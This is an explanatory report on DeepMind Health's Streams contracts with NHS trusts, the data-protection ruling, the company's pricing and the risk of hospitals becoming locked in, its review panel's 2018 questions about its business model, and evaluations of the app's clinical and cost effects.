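# DeepMind Health's plan to earn money from the NHS, and its review panel's questions about it

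## DeepMind Health, its hospital customers and its review panel

DeepMind Health was the health division of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company in the same corporate group as Google. Its main product was Streams, a mobile app that showed doctors and nurses test results and warned them when a patient might be getting worse. In 2016 and 2017, DeepMind Health agreed to supply Streams to four public hospital groups in England at little or no initial cost. It did not say publicly how it would earn money from this work in the long run, and an outside panel it had set up to review its conduct pressed it to explain.

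Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It remained a separate legal entity under Alphabet, the holding company that also owns Google. Suleyman led the health work, which began in July 2015 when clinicians from the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust approached the company. DeepMind set up its health division, DeepMind Health, in February 2016. In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, a critical study of the first hospital deals, Powles and Hodson (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had no experience of providing healthcare services.

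DeepMind Health's customers were trusts within the National Health Service (NHS), which is funded mainly by taxes and treats patients free of charge. An NHS trust is a public organisation, with its own board, that runs one or more hospitals or another service such as ambulances. Foundation trusts, such as the Royal Free, are more independent of the health ministry than other trusts. England had more than 200 trusts at the end of the 2010s, and each signed its own supplier contracts, so DeepMind had to win customers one at a time.

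### What Streams did

The first version of Streams dealt with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that it affects 13 to 18 per cent of people admitted to hospital. It has few or no symptoms early on, and staff find it mainly through blood tests that show a rise in creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys clear quickly. A hospital receives many hundreds of test results of all kinds each day, and clinicians have to keep checking whether the one they need has arrived.

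Royal Free London, in *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* (2016), explained how the app shortened that wait. Blood results and other clinical data travelled over an encrypted link to a system that analysed them as they came in. If creatinine had changed significantly, the system sent an alert to a specialist's phone within seconds, along with the patient history relevant to treatment. The specialist could then follow the patient's recovery in the app. Because the system drew on several sites, it could also compare blood tests from different laboratories.

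Streams put alerts from a standard algorithm for acute kidney injury on a phone, and it used no artificial intelligence. NHS England, the body that oversees the health service nationally, had issued the algorithm in June 2014 and recommended that hospitals adopt it widely. The algorithm needs an earlier creatinine measurement for comparison, so it cannot help a patient who has never had the test. DeepMind acknowledged that the algorithm could miss cases or misjudge their severity.

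Powles and Hodson wrote that neither DeepMind nor the Royal Free had adequately explained why an AI company was a good choice to build what was mainly a display for hospital data. Suleyman and Dominic King, DeepMind Health's clinical lead, later gave part of an answer in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), which described Streams as ready for more advanced technology in future, including AI-generated alerts. On that account, the kidney app was a first step, and its early price would be little guide to what DeepMind hoped to sell later.

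There was little evidence in these years that the app saved time. Before deployment, the Royal Free forecast that a fuller version would free half a million staff hours a year, the equivalent of more than 150 nurses. Suleyman and King reported that nurses using the first version said they saved up to two hours a day. In its response to the review panel in June 2018, DeepMind Health still called such reports anecdotes and was waiting for a peer-reviewed evaluation.

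### The agreements

Six sets of documents, three of them with the Royal Free, made up the Streams business by the end of 2017.

| Date | NHS trust | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 29 or 30 September 2015 | Royal Free London | Information sharing agreement with Google UK Limited, for two years |
| 28 January 2016 | Royal Free London | Memorandum of understanding with DeepMind, not legally binding |
| 10 November 2016 | Royal Free London | Services agreement and information processing agreement with DeepMind, for a five-year partnership; a letter ending the Google UK agreement |
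| 22 December 2016 (announcement) | Imperial College Healthcare | Five-year agreement for Streams and a data interface |
| 21 June 2017 (announcement) | Taunton and Somerset | Five-year agreement for Streams |
| 5 November 2017 (announcement) | Yeovil District Hospital | Five-year agreement for Streams |

Royal Free London dated the first of its agreements 30 September 2015 in a list attached to its *Request for Information* (2016), a letter to the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on patient confidentiality. Powles and Hodson give 29 September, as does medConfidential (2016), a group that campaigns for medical privacy. According to medConfidential, the "cofounder and head of applied AI" signed the agreement on behalf of Google UK.

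That first agreement was eight pages long and covered much more than kidneys. Powles and Hodson quote its purposes, which included tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It also included plans for a platform to provide "analytics as a service for NHS Hospital Trusts", which suggests a product for hospitals in general, not only the Royal Free.

The memorandum of January 2016 was broader still, providing for quarterly meetings to set priorities among possible products, such as software to predict which patients would deteriorate or to manage beds. The Royal Free hoped for "reputational gain from a strategic alliance" with DeepMind. Powles and Hodson concluded that DeepMind wanted a place to test products and, above all, data for machine learning research. The public learned of the memorandum only in June 2016, through a freedom of information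 request. It never bound either side. Two years later, legal auditors advised the trust to end it, and King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, agreed that it was "no longer relevant" to DeepMind's work.

The contracts of November 2016 are the most important for understanding DeepMind Health's commercial plans. Under them, DeepMind replaced Google UK as the supplier. The services agreement set out what DeepMind would provide and on what commercial terms, and the information processing agreement governed its handling of patient data. DeepMind published both with few redactions. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) judged the new arrangement much better than the old one, and closer to the usual relationship between the NHS and an IT supplier.

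DeepMind announced its second hospital customer, Imperial, in *Bringing the best of mobile technology to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust* (2016). Their relationship began before the contract, through Hark, an app for assigning clinical tasks that researchers at Imperial College London had developed. Hark became part of DeepMind in early 2016 and was the basis for the same function in Streams. The trust said in *New technology partnership to help patient safety and care* that its agreement did not allow any use of AI.

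The next two customers were in Somerset. DeepMind's *Enhancing patient safety at Taunton and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) announced the company's first Streams deal outside London, with alerts for worrying changes in vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. At Yeovil, according to DeepMind's *Bringing Streams to Yeovil District Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2017), staff would enter vital signs into the app and read test results at the bedside. In June 2018 the review panel still listed Imperial, Taunton and Yeovil as deployments to come that year, and Imperial did not announce its roll-out until January 2019. For most of the debate about DeepMind's business model, therefore, the company had four Streams contracts but only one hospital group using the app.

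Two other trusts, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals, were not Streams customers but supplied DeepMind Health with data for AI research. Moorfields provided about one million anonymised eye scans for DeepMind's software to search for signs of disease. University College London Hospitals provided 700 anonymised scans for a project on radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. An expert needs about four hours to mark out the tumour and the surrounding healthy tissue for this treatment, a task DeepMind wanted to automate. Both projects had research approval. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* reports a breakthrough from August 2018, a system that had learned to identify signs of eye disease from thousands of old scans.

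Streams customers received a working service, for which DeepMind might one day charge. In the research deals, DeepMind's partners gave it scans, and it kept the algorithms it trained on them. Powles and Hodson argued that this chance to train algorithms on real health data was, in effect, DeepMind's compensation.

### The patient records and the Information Commissioner's ruling

DeepMind Health faced public distrust well before the panel took up the question of money. In October and November 2015 the Royal Free transferred the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients, covering five years, so that DeepMind could test Streams. Nobody had asked the patients or told them. The scale of the transfer was not mentioned at the public launch in February 2016, but an investigation by the magazine *New Scientist* revealed it in April. On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham,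 whose office (the ICO) enforces the Data Protection Act, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the act (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). Denham said patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records. She also found that the trust had not shown why a test needed so many records, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*.

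The ruling fell on the hospital and not on DeepMind because data-protection law places the main responsibility on the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and only on its instructions. The 2015 agreement made the Royal Free the controller and DeepMind the processor. Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind seemed to have considerable discretion over what it did with the records, and so was arguably a joint controller. Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve whom the review panel had commissioned, disagreed, as did Denham. Suleyman and King welcomed her decision but admitted that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data and public fears about a large technology firm in healthcare.

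DeepMind's status as a data processor also limited how it could make money. A processor cannot lawfully use a hospital's records for its own purposes, and DeepMind Health told the panel that its contracts confined it to improving care on the trusts' instructions. The obvious way to make money from Streams was to charge the hospitals.

### The review panel

DeepMind announced DeepMind Health and its Independent Review Panel together in February 2016. The panel's nine members elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair. The other eight were Richard Horton, John Tooke, Mike Bracken, Eileen Burbidge, Donal O'Donoghue, Martin Bromiley, Matthew Taylor and Elisabeth Buggins. Suleyman wrote that the company had looked for people with relevant expertise who "could be angry and critical".

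The panel had wide freedom for a body created by the company it reviewed. Members signed a short pledge but no non-disclosure agreement, could speak to the press whenever they wished, and saw the contracts without redactions. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and agreed to raise the sum after the panel spent £59,315 in the first year. Members chose the experts without asking for the company's approval. Besides Wainman's legal opinion, they commissioned a security firm to test the app and the data centre, and specialist doctors to judge whether each project was clinically useful. Their one duty was to publish an annual report. The first report, published in July 2017, left the business model to the second, which addressed it in June 2018.

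Powles and Hodson, writing before either report, argued that people hand-picked by DeepMind were unlikely to hold views fundamentally at odds with the company's, and that the members were in a sense rewarded with reputation. The first report partly counters this, because in it the panel criticised the original data agreement and DeepMind's public engagement. But the panel also conceded the point about selection. Suleyman had appointed every member personally, by a method the panel called "ad hoc".

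In 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel recorded new rules that made its arrangement with the company more formal and tied the two more closely together. Members had worked unpaid, as a mark of independence, but some could not spare the time. The panel therefore proposed that DeepMind pay each member an honorarium of £6,157 a year, with a supplement for the chair. For nine people that comes to about £55,400, more than the panel's whole original budget. The company also asked for at least five working days' notice of anything that members meant to publish outside the annual report, so that it could prepare a response. This gave it no power to stop publication.

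DeepMind's control over the panel's membership was the more serious limit. The chair and a representative of DeepMind Health would nominate new reviewers together, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI, the post whose holder had signed the 2015 agreement for Google UK, would make the final decision. The panel accepted all these terms. By the time of the 2018 report, three new reviewers, David Lock, Maxine Mackintosh and Jeremy Taylor, were due to replace Bracken, Bromiley and Horton.

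## The 2016 Royal Free contract: price and dependence on the supplier

The Royal Free paid DeepMind very little for Streams under their five-year services agreement of November 2016, but Mustafa Suleyman expected the trust to pay a market price once the agreement ended. By then, the trust might depend too heavily on Streams to reject the higher price. The trust refused to publish what it was paying, so outsiders could not tell how large the increase might be.

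### What the Royal Free paid

Accounts differ on whether DeepMind charged for Streams. In November 2016 DeepMind said it charged a "modest fee" that was "almost nothing", according to The Verge (2016). In March 2017 a company spokesman told Digital Health, a news site about health service technology, that the trust was paying a minimal amount for maintenance and service costs. But in June 2018 Science|Business described the app as free to use so far. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* also reported that DeepMind had provided it for free and planned to start charging.

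"Nearly free" is more accurate than "free", at least for the Royal Free. Both reports of a payment came from DeepMind, and the later articles may have rounded a small sum down to nothing. Hospital software suppliers commonly charge for a licence and installation as well as yearly support. According to the spokesman, the Royal Free was paying only for support, and at a low rate. King (2018) explained in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the company wanted to prove that its technology improved care and reduced costs before "charging for the early stages" of its work.

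The contract ran until 2021. According to *Key Q&A for media*, a confidential briefing that the Royal Free sent to the National Data Guardian in November 2016, the partnership would continue after that only if both sides agreed. Otherwise, DeepMind would return the patient data to the trust or destroy it before the end date. The trust therefore had no guarantee that it could keep Streams after 2021, or that the price would stay the same if it did.

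Suleyman told Digital Health in an interview that he expected prices to "default to market rate" after five years, and that the Royal Free expected this too. He gave no figure or method for calculating one. A market rate is fairly easy to find for a kidney alert, because other companies sold them, but much harder to find for the broad platform that DeepMind hoped Streams would become. Suleyman also wanted to move towards payment based on patients' outcomes, which would have made the future bill even harder to predict. His forecast was never tested under the original contract, because the trust replaced it with an agreement with Google Health UK in September 2019.

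### How much the app was worth to the hospital

The most the trust could sensibly pay for Streams depended on how much the app saved it. In *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, Connell, Raine and colleagues (2019) estimated this saving by comparing the trust's Royal Free Hospital, which used Streams, with its Barnet General Hospital, which did not. The average cost of a stay for a patient with acute kidney injury fell by £2,323 at the Royal Free and by £201 at Barnet between May–September 2016 and the same months of 2017. The difference, about £2,123 per stay, is the estimated saving from the app and the specialist response that went with it.

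A second calculation, using a longer period before the launch, gave a saving of £1,631. Connell and colleagues concluded that the system would save money overall if the technology cost less than about £1,600 per stay. They counted 480 confirmed cases among Royal Free inpatients in five months, or about 1,150 a year. If each case was a separate stay, DeepMind could have charged roughly £1.8 million a year before the saving disappeared.

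That figure is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval around the £1,631 estimate runs from £44 to £3,218, which would put the break-even charge between about £50,000 and £3.7 million a year. Connell and colleagues also found no improvement in patients' recovery of kidney function, and they could not say what had caused the savings. Suleyman and King co-wrote the paper, yet the team wrote that it could not collect the cost of the technology. The evaluation therefore could not show whether Streams saved the trust money after DeepMind's charges.

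### What the public could learn

In December 2016 a Business Insider journalist made a freedom of information request asking how much the Royal Free was paying for Streams. Alison Macdonald, the trust's board secretary, refused to say. Business Insider's *The NHS refused to reveal how much it's paying Google's DeepMind* printed her reply in full. She cited section 43(2) of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a public body withhold information if releasing it would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, including its own. The body must also decide that the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure.

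Macdonald accepted that there was a presumption in favour of disclosure, which could make the trust more accountable for its decisions and spending. Her only argument against disclosure was that a supplier's competitors could obtain sensitive information. She decided in favour of withholding the information without explaining why that argument was stronger.

This argument has some force, because a supplier that gives one hospital a discount does not want every later customer to demand the same. But the later customers were other NHS trusts, also spending public money, and secrecy weakened their negotiating position. There were many such trusts. Suleyman told Digital Health in March 2017 that there were "not many trusts that we haven't spoken to", and trusts in Southampton and Sheffield had mentioned DeepMind in their board papers.

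DeepMind declined to comment on the refusal. Business Insider expected it to argue that other technology companies also kept the value of their NHS contracts private. Julia Powles, who was then preparing her study of the hospital deals, rejected the comparison with ordinary suppliers such as Cerner, an electronic patient records company. She said DeepMind was supplying products for some patients while "collecting and holding data on everyone". Her objection was more about data than money, but it is a reason for holding DeepMind to a stricter standard of openness about both.

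The redacted contract that DeepMind published did not show the price either, although the company was unusually open about how it would handle patient data. Suleyman told Digital Health that he could not think of anyone else in the industry who published contracts online. In July 2017 the office of the National Data Guardian (2017) released some of its correspondence with the Royal Free, including a summary of the agreements. The trust had redacted the summary, again on commercial grounds. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, whose members had seen the full contracts, linked only to redacted copies in its 2018 report.

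Even less is known about what the other three trusts paid. Business Insider reported that the financial terms of the Imperial deal were also undisclosed. DeepMind (2016) called that partnership "similar" to the one with the Royal Free, and all four contracts were for five years. DeepMind (2017) wrote of "similarly strong agreements" with other trusts, but in a passage about the rules for patient information. King's remark about not charging for early work applied to the whole company, so Imperial, Taunton and Yeovil probably had low prices too. DeepMind confirmed both a small payment and an expected rise only for the Royal Free.

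### How a hospital becomes dependent on a supplier

Economists say a customer is locked in to a supplier when leaving would cost more than staying, even if a rival is better or cheaper. This can happen without anyone breaking a contract.

Dependence on the supplier begins with a low price. Digital Health observed that DeepMind's offer could entice a trust struggling to find the millions of pounds it needed for new technology. A trust that pays almost nothing also has less reason to compare suppliers carefully or to bargain over what will happen in five years.

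Next, the hospital connects the app to its other systems. Streams needed a constant supply of data from the laboratory and patients' electronic records. According to *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*, a companion to the cost study, it received this data through Health Level Seven version 2, a messaging standard for hospital computer systems. DeepMind copied the data to its own data centre for processing. Sanjay Gautama, Imperial's chief clinical information officer, said in Digital Health's *Google Deepmind and Imperial in streams deal* (2016) that apps must link securely to the main patient record to be useful and safe. A rival app would need its own connections, and the hospital would have to test them before doctors could rely on them.

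Royal Free staff built their work around the app. Specialists trained before the launch, then used the app to decide which patients to see first and to message colleagues. To change supplier, the hospital would have to retrain them and guard against missed alerts during the changeover. Suleyman described the early work as an opportunity to learn "how you effect behaviour change" in a hospital.

When the contract ends, the hospital has to compare the supplier's new price with a rival's price plus the cost of switching. The supplier can therefore charge more than its rivals and still keep the customer.

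At first, the Royal Free did not depend heavily on Streams. The trust's media briefing described the first users as dozens of staff in the kidney team. It also said Streams would supplement the hospital's existing systems, and the trust would not turn any of them off. Doctors could still get the same results on a desktop computer. NHS England had published the algorithm behind the alerts, so any company could use it. At least one trust, Yeovil, was later able to decline a new contract with Google, according to PYMNTS's *UK Hospitals Sign Patient Data Deals With Google*.

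Dependence would have grown if DeepMind had carried out its plans. UKAuthority's *Royal Free London Trust and DeepMind mark announcement* listed sepsis and organ failure among the conditions that Streams would cover next. At Yeovil, nurses were to enter patients' vital signs into the app. A hospital can give up a second way of viewing blood tests more easily than it can give up the system its nurses use to record vital signs.

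### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital pays £10,000 a year for an app under a five-year contract. Rival apps of equal quality cost £100,000 a year. Switching to one would cost a further £300,000, made up of £150,000 for new data connections, £60,000 for training and £90,000 for temporarily running both apps. When the contract ends, the supplier names a price for the next five years.

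| New yearly price | Five-year cost of staying | Five-year cost of leaving, if the move costs £300,000 | Five-year cost of leaving, if the move costs £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £500,000 | £800,000 | £550,000 |
| £150,000 | £750,000 | £800,000 | £550,000 |
| £170,000 | £850,000 | £800,000 | £550,000 |

At £100,000 a year, the hospital's bill has risen tenfold, but the hospital is paying the market rate, as Suleyman expected the Royal Free to do. At £150,000, it is paying 50% more than the market rate and would still lose money by leaving. Leaving saves the hospital money only if the supplier charges more than £160,000 a year, which is the rival's price plus one-fifth of the cost of moving. If the move cost only £50,000, that limit would fall to £110,000.

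Even a locked-in hospital may save money for a while. If it pays £10,000 a year for five years and £150,000 a year for the next five, it spends £800,000, compared with £1 million at a market rate of £100,000 a year. After a third five-year contract at £150,000 a year, it has spent £1.55 million, compared with £1.5 million at the market rate. A cheap first contract is safer if the hospital agrees the later price at the outset or keeps the cost of changing supplier low.

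### Open standards and control of the interface

DeepMind responded to fears of lock-in mainly by saying that it built Streams on open standards, which make switching suppliers cheaper. When it announced the Imperial deal, it promised an interface based on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR gives software a common format for items such as test results, and a common way to request them. Without such a standard, a developer may have to build a separate link to each hospital system. Suleyman wrote that the open design of the Royal Free system would lower the barrier to entry for other developers.

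DeepMind Health gave the review panel a fuller defence in 2018. It did not require hospitals to use it exclusively, and said that other companies' existing and future software could work alongside its own. It belonged to INTEROPen, a group that develops open standards for health and social care, and had hosted a two-day event with the group for more than 300 people in March 2017. It also planned to build many features of Streams as modules that a hospital could easily swap for another supplier's. The panel, which had warned about monopoly power, found these commitments encouraging.

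An open format would help a hospital that wanted to leave its supplier, but it does not determine who controls the interface. If other apps can reach the hospital's data only through one supplier's server, a rival developer can read the published standard and write compatible software, but still needs permission to connect and may have to pay. If the hospital then ends its contract with that supplier, the rival's app stops working too. A hospital avoids this problem if it owns the interface or is free to install a second one from another company.

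A contract can protect the hospital by stating who may run a FHIR server, who may connect to it and at what charge, and what the supplier must hand over when it leaves. DeepMind Health's answer to the panel on competition covered standards and exclusivity but none of these points. The company had also left open the possibility of charging for access. When a reporter asked in 2016 whether it meant to make money from the interface, Suleyman replied, "I don't know", according to The Verge. The swappable modules were still only an intention in June 2018.

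### Rival suppliers

A hospital can leave its supplier only if another company sells a suitable product, and in 2017 several did. Patientrack had developed a similar kidney alert with Western Sussex Hospitals in 2016. Royal Liverpool and Broadgreen University Hospitals were testing one with the software company iSoft as early as 2012.

Donald Kennedy, Patientrack's managing director, told Digital Health that DeepMind was bringing new ideas. But he said his company was already working with many hospitals "every day" to do much of what Streams offered, and he would have liked that work to receive the same attention. Larger suppliers were less concerned about the competition. Geoff Segal of Cerner expected DeepMind to be a positive influence, while Mike Fuller of InterSystems saw great potential but worried about privacy and consent.

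In that article, none of them complained about DeepMind's price, although it could have hurt the smaller companies most. DeepMind belonged to one of the world's richest corporate groups and could afford to supply Streams for almost nothing for five years. A small company that depended on sales to hospitals could not match that for long. If enough trusts had taken the offer, some rivals might have left the market before 2021, and the rest would have had less reason to keep their prices low.

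## The review panel's questions about profit, and DeepMind's answers

In June 2018 the review panel asked DeepMind Health to explain publicly how it would make money. The company answered that it would charge hospitals a fair fee and, where possible, link payment to improvements in care. It gave no prices, and it did not say how it would keep its promises if its management changed or Alphabet decided against them. A year later, an evaluation of Streams found lower hospital costs but no improvement in patients' recovery. A fee based on results would therefore have depended heavily on which results the contract specified.

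### The question before 2018

In September 2016, within months of its launch, DeepMind Health held a forum at its offices for more than 130 patients, carers and members of the public. Suleyman and King (2016) reported in *Putting patients at the heart of DeepMind Health* that participants wanted business models to be open and linked to "outcomes that actually matter to patients". The two promised to debate the subject openly.

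The panel put off the question of profit in its first report, in 2017. In the foreword, Julian Huppert wrote that the second report would probably study DeepMind Health's business model "and its consequences on other companies". He also asked at what stage an organisation like Alphabet becomes "simply too powerful". The rest of the report does not discuss revenue.

Its closing chapters come closest to the subject of profit when they discuss how DeepMind chose its projects. Hospital staff had inundated the company with requests to adapt Streams to other conditions, and the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel could not tell how it ranked them. The panel wanted clearer principles for choosing, and urged the company to favour work that would connect hospitals with family doctors and mental health services. In 2018 the panel checked whether DeepMind had picked easier or "commercially more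 attractive" problems over important ones, and was satisfied that it had not.

In its reply to the panel's first report, *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017), DeepMind promised to work more with patients, the public and professional bodies. The reply did not mention the business model, but the panel had not yet asked the company to explain it.

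### Why a cheap service made people suspicious

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel devoted a chapter of its 2018 report to the business model. The chapter began with the public's growing distrust of large technology companies. Earlier that year, people had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of a vast number of Facebook users. The panel quoted the saying "if a product is free, you're the product", meaning that a company with a free product probably earns money from its users' data or attention. Because Streams cost almost nothing, handled medical records and came from a sister company of Google, the panel thought it natural for people to ask where the money would come from.

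The review panel wanted the public to know that DeepMind's revenue would come from a source they considered appropriate, and that the company would keep its promises. The panel also worried that a cheap service now might leave the next generation with excessive costs or too little control.

Selling patient data, even without names, or using it to tune advertising would have caused "considerable sensitivity". The panel had seen no sign that DeepMind Health planned or wanted to do either, and every contract it reviewed restricted how the company could use data. The members had read the contracts without redactions, so this is good evidence about the agreements then in force, but it could not show what the company might ask for in later ones.

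The panel then suggested other explanations. DeepMind Health might accept that it would never make a profit in Britain and use its experience there to earn money abroad. The panel said that the same ethical standards should then apply in those other countries. The health work might instead be meant to build the DeepMind or Alphabet brand, or to bring customers to other Google services such as cloud storage. It might also be a charitable venture. The panel did not offer evidence for any of these explanations or say which it thought most likely.

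The panel's members had discussed the business model with DeepMind in detail and knew more than they published. They knew that the company had not settled some questions. They wrote that they did not believe there was an undisclosed profit motive or a hidden agenda, but that the public would suspect one if DeepMind stayed silent. Readers could not check this judgment because the discussions were private.

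The chapter ended with three recommendations. DeepMind Health should:

- be transparent about its business model;
- specify exactly how it would work with other parts of Alphabet, and what data it could ever transfer to them;
- investigate ways to make its public commitments reliable, even those that were not legally binding, if its leadership changed or its owners made a different decision.

### Who would pay, and how much

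The panel had also written 12 principles for judging the company, which were meant to go beyond legal requirements. Under the principle on reasonable profit, DeepMind Health should not use "its assets or position" to extract excessive profits from the public sector. It should also, as far as possible, run contracts on an open-book basis, letting customers see its costs and profit margin.

DeepMind Health assessed itself against each principle, and the panel printed the answers in the same report. On reasonable profit, the company wrote that it had to earn "a reasonable rate of return" if its work was to last. It said it would charge hospitals "a fair fee" for a useful service in the near term, as other health technology suppliers did, and reinvest its profits in its long-term mission to improve healthcare. It preferred payment based on results, but said health systems still relied on paying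 a fee for each service. It therefore committed to linking payments to measurable improvements in clinical outcomes and patients' experience where possible.

This made clear that the profit was supposed to come from charging hospitals. The panel's suggestion on the next page that the company might not intend to make money at all therefore looks odd. Huppert knew about the plan to charge. In Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, he said he was pleased about it because he wanted the work to be sustainable, but that the NHS needed to know the details as soon as possible, before it came to depend on a system it could not afford.

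DeepMind did not define a fair fee or a reasonable return, or say whether it would show hospitals its accounts. Its promise to reinvest profits did not limit the price, since a company can charge a high price and still reinvest the profits.

The company's formal response, published on 15 June 2018, was vaguer than its self-assessment. King wrote that DeepMind Health was still developing its "longer-term business model and roadmap" and would share its ideas once they were further along. The commitment to link payments to outcomes where possible became a plan to "continue to explore outcomes-based elements".

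DeepMind's own research gave it a reason to be more specific. Since August 2017 it had held interviews, focus groups and workshops to ask patients, NHS staff and others how a technology company should behave in healthcare. Participants cared most about transparency. DeepMind already published its contracts, but participants were more interested in its priorities and its roadmap, which it did not yet have ready.

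### What hospitals would receive for their data

Another of the panel's principles was that patients and health organisations should benefit appropriately from what the company learned from their data. This mattered most for the research projects that used hospitals' scans.

DeepMind replied that the value of such technology came from expertise in machine learning, medicine and safe software, and from the work of making the data usable, as well as from the data itself. The company listed several ways to give something back: free or discounted use of the finished product, direct payments, a share of revenue, or an improved dataset for future research. It did not say which of these a hospital could expect, and it expected the discussion to continue for months and years.

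Moorfields Eye Hospital had already received an improved dataset, as DeepMind had helped to remove coding errors and prepare the eye scans for research. Moorfields kept control of the dataset and could share the scans with other organisations or stop supplying them to DeepMind. Researchers soon presented eight posters based on the dataset at an international conference. The dataset benefited Moorfields, but the hospital had no claim on the income from any product that DeepMind might build with the scans.

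### Competition

The panel warned that DeepMind Health could acquire "excessive monopoly power" even without its links to Alphabet. It did not want hospitals locked in to DeepMind's products once they no longer made financial or clinical sense. Under its anti-monopoly principle, the panel therefore asked the company to promote competition, encourage smaller firms into the market and make its systems work with those of other suppliers.

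Besides the open standards and lack of exclusivity clauses already described, DeepMind cited its support for start-ups, including mentoring for their founders. It had also created realistic records of imaginary hospital patients, which developers could use to test software without risking anyone's privacy. By July 2017 it had begun sharing these records with a few other companies.

Such help makes it easier for a small firm to build a product, but does not help it compete on price with a rival that charges almost nothing. In 2017 the panel planned to study how DeepMind's business model affected other companies. Its 2018 chapter contains no evidence from any of them, so it remained unclear whether low prices were driving out competitors.

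### Links with Google and the durability of promises

DeepMind Health promised on its website that "data will never be connected to Google accounts or services". The panel asked whether people could rely on this, because one research project seemed to contradict it. In November 2017 DeepMind had begun working with the Cancer Research UK Imperial Centre and Google's own health researchers on software to detect breast cancer. The project started with old mammograms from about 7,500 women, with identifying information removed by the supplier. According to its description, the project would use a Google cloud service.

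Storing anonymous scans on Google's computers did not break the promise if "connected" means linking a patient's records to that person's Google account, but it clearly did if "connected" means sending health data to any Google service. The panel was not worried about security, and noted that many major companies used Google's cloud because it was safe. But it asked DeepMind to explain the promise in simple language.

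King did not answer the second recommendation. He wrote that hospital trusts remained "in full control of the data" and that DeepMind could use patient data only on its partners' instructions. He explained who made the decisions, but not what "connected" meant or what data could ever go to other parts of Alphabet.

In its third recommendation, the panel urged DeepMind Health to find a stronger way to separate itself from both Alphabet and the rest of DeepMind. The panel accepted that laws and regulations would bind any future management, but it was less sure about the company's voluntary ethical commitments, which a new chief executive could drop or Alphabet could overrule. Huppert told Bloomberg that Mustafa Suleyman had given assurances about independence from Google on data sharing. Huppert wanted the company to make them public and binding, so that they would still hold if Suleyman left.

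King replied by offering to clarify the "binding legal frameworks" of the NHS partnerships, which covered the commitments the panel already considered secure. He proposed nothing to protect the company's voluntary commitments. In November 2018, the company announced that the Streams team would join Google.

### Reactions to the 2018 report

Journalists mostly repeated the panel's concerns. Lovett's trade press article *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* called the source of revenue "still murky" and gave as much attention to the danger of monopoly. Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018) reported the panel's request and the company's promise of a future plan without comment.

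Others treated the report mainly as a story about privacy. Computer Weekly's *DeepMind Health must be transparent to gain public trust, review finds* led with the need to assure people their data was safe. Science|Business saw the unexplained business model as a sign that control of patient data would matter more as AI spread through medicine. None of these articles quoted a hospital, a rival supplier or an economist on what DeepMind might charge. Huppert told Bloomberg that the company was doing "an excellent job overall", which was more favourable than the headlines.

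### Testing payment by results

Suleyman had been promoting outcome-based payment since at least March 2017. He told Digital Health that he wanted to move towards it over the next five years and called it "one of the most significant systematic positive impacts we could have". The model appeals to hospitals because they pay little if the product does not work. But to write such a contract, the hospital and the supplier must agree which outcome to measure, what to compare it with and how much of any change to credit to the supplier.

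In June 2018 DeepMind had only preliminary results for Streams. The panel found them promising but would not make a formal judgement without a rigorous evaluation. That evaluation appeared in July 2019, nearly two years after its main data collection ended. Connell and colleagues reported on patients who developed acute kidney injury in hospital. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) covered patients who already had it on arrival at the emergency department.

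Both studies tested the Streams app together with a set treatment protocol that specialists and nurses followed when they received alerts. The Royal Free Hospital ran this system for 18 weeks from 8 May 2017, with 47 clinicians sharing six iPhones. The researchers compared patients' outcomes with those from May 2016 to January 2017, and with outcomes over the same periods at Barnet General Hospital, which did not use Streams. They looked for a sudden change when the system began and for a change in the trend afterwards. Two researchers checked every alert, because the NHS algorithm can raise false alarms.

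The main measure was whether a patient's creatinine returned to within 120 per cent of its usual level before discharge. The table gives some results as odds ratios, in which 1 means no change. The brackets contain the 95 per cent confidence interval. If this includes 1, the study did not find a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Developed the condition in hospital | Arrived with the condition |
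|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) time before a specialist viewed an alert | 14 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Immediate change in recovery at the Royal Free | 1.00 (0.58–1.71) | 1.03 (0.56–1.87) |
| Difference between that change and Barnet's | 1.24 (0.53–2.92) | 1.10 (0.48–2.53) |
| Immediate change in deaths within 30 days at the Royal Free | 1.18 (0.55–2.52) | 0.44 (0.19–1.01) |

Neither study showed that the system improved recovery. Among emergency patients, the recovery trend at the Royal Free improved, but not significantly more than at Barnet. The clearest gains were in how quickly and reliably staff acted. In a sample of emergency cases, doctors failed to recognise 33 of 266 (12.4 per cent) before the system began and 8 of 242 (3.3 per cent) afterwards. The median time they took to stop or adjust drugs that could harm the kidneys fell from 207.5 to 145 minutes. The researchers had no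 equivalent figures from Barnet, so something else at the Royal Free may have contributed to these gains.

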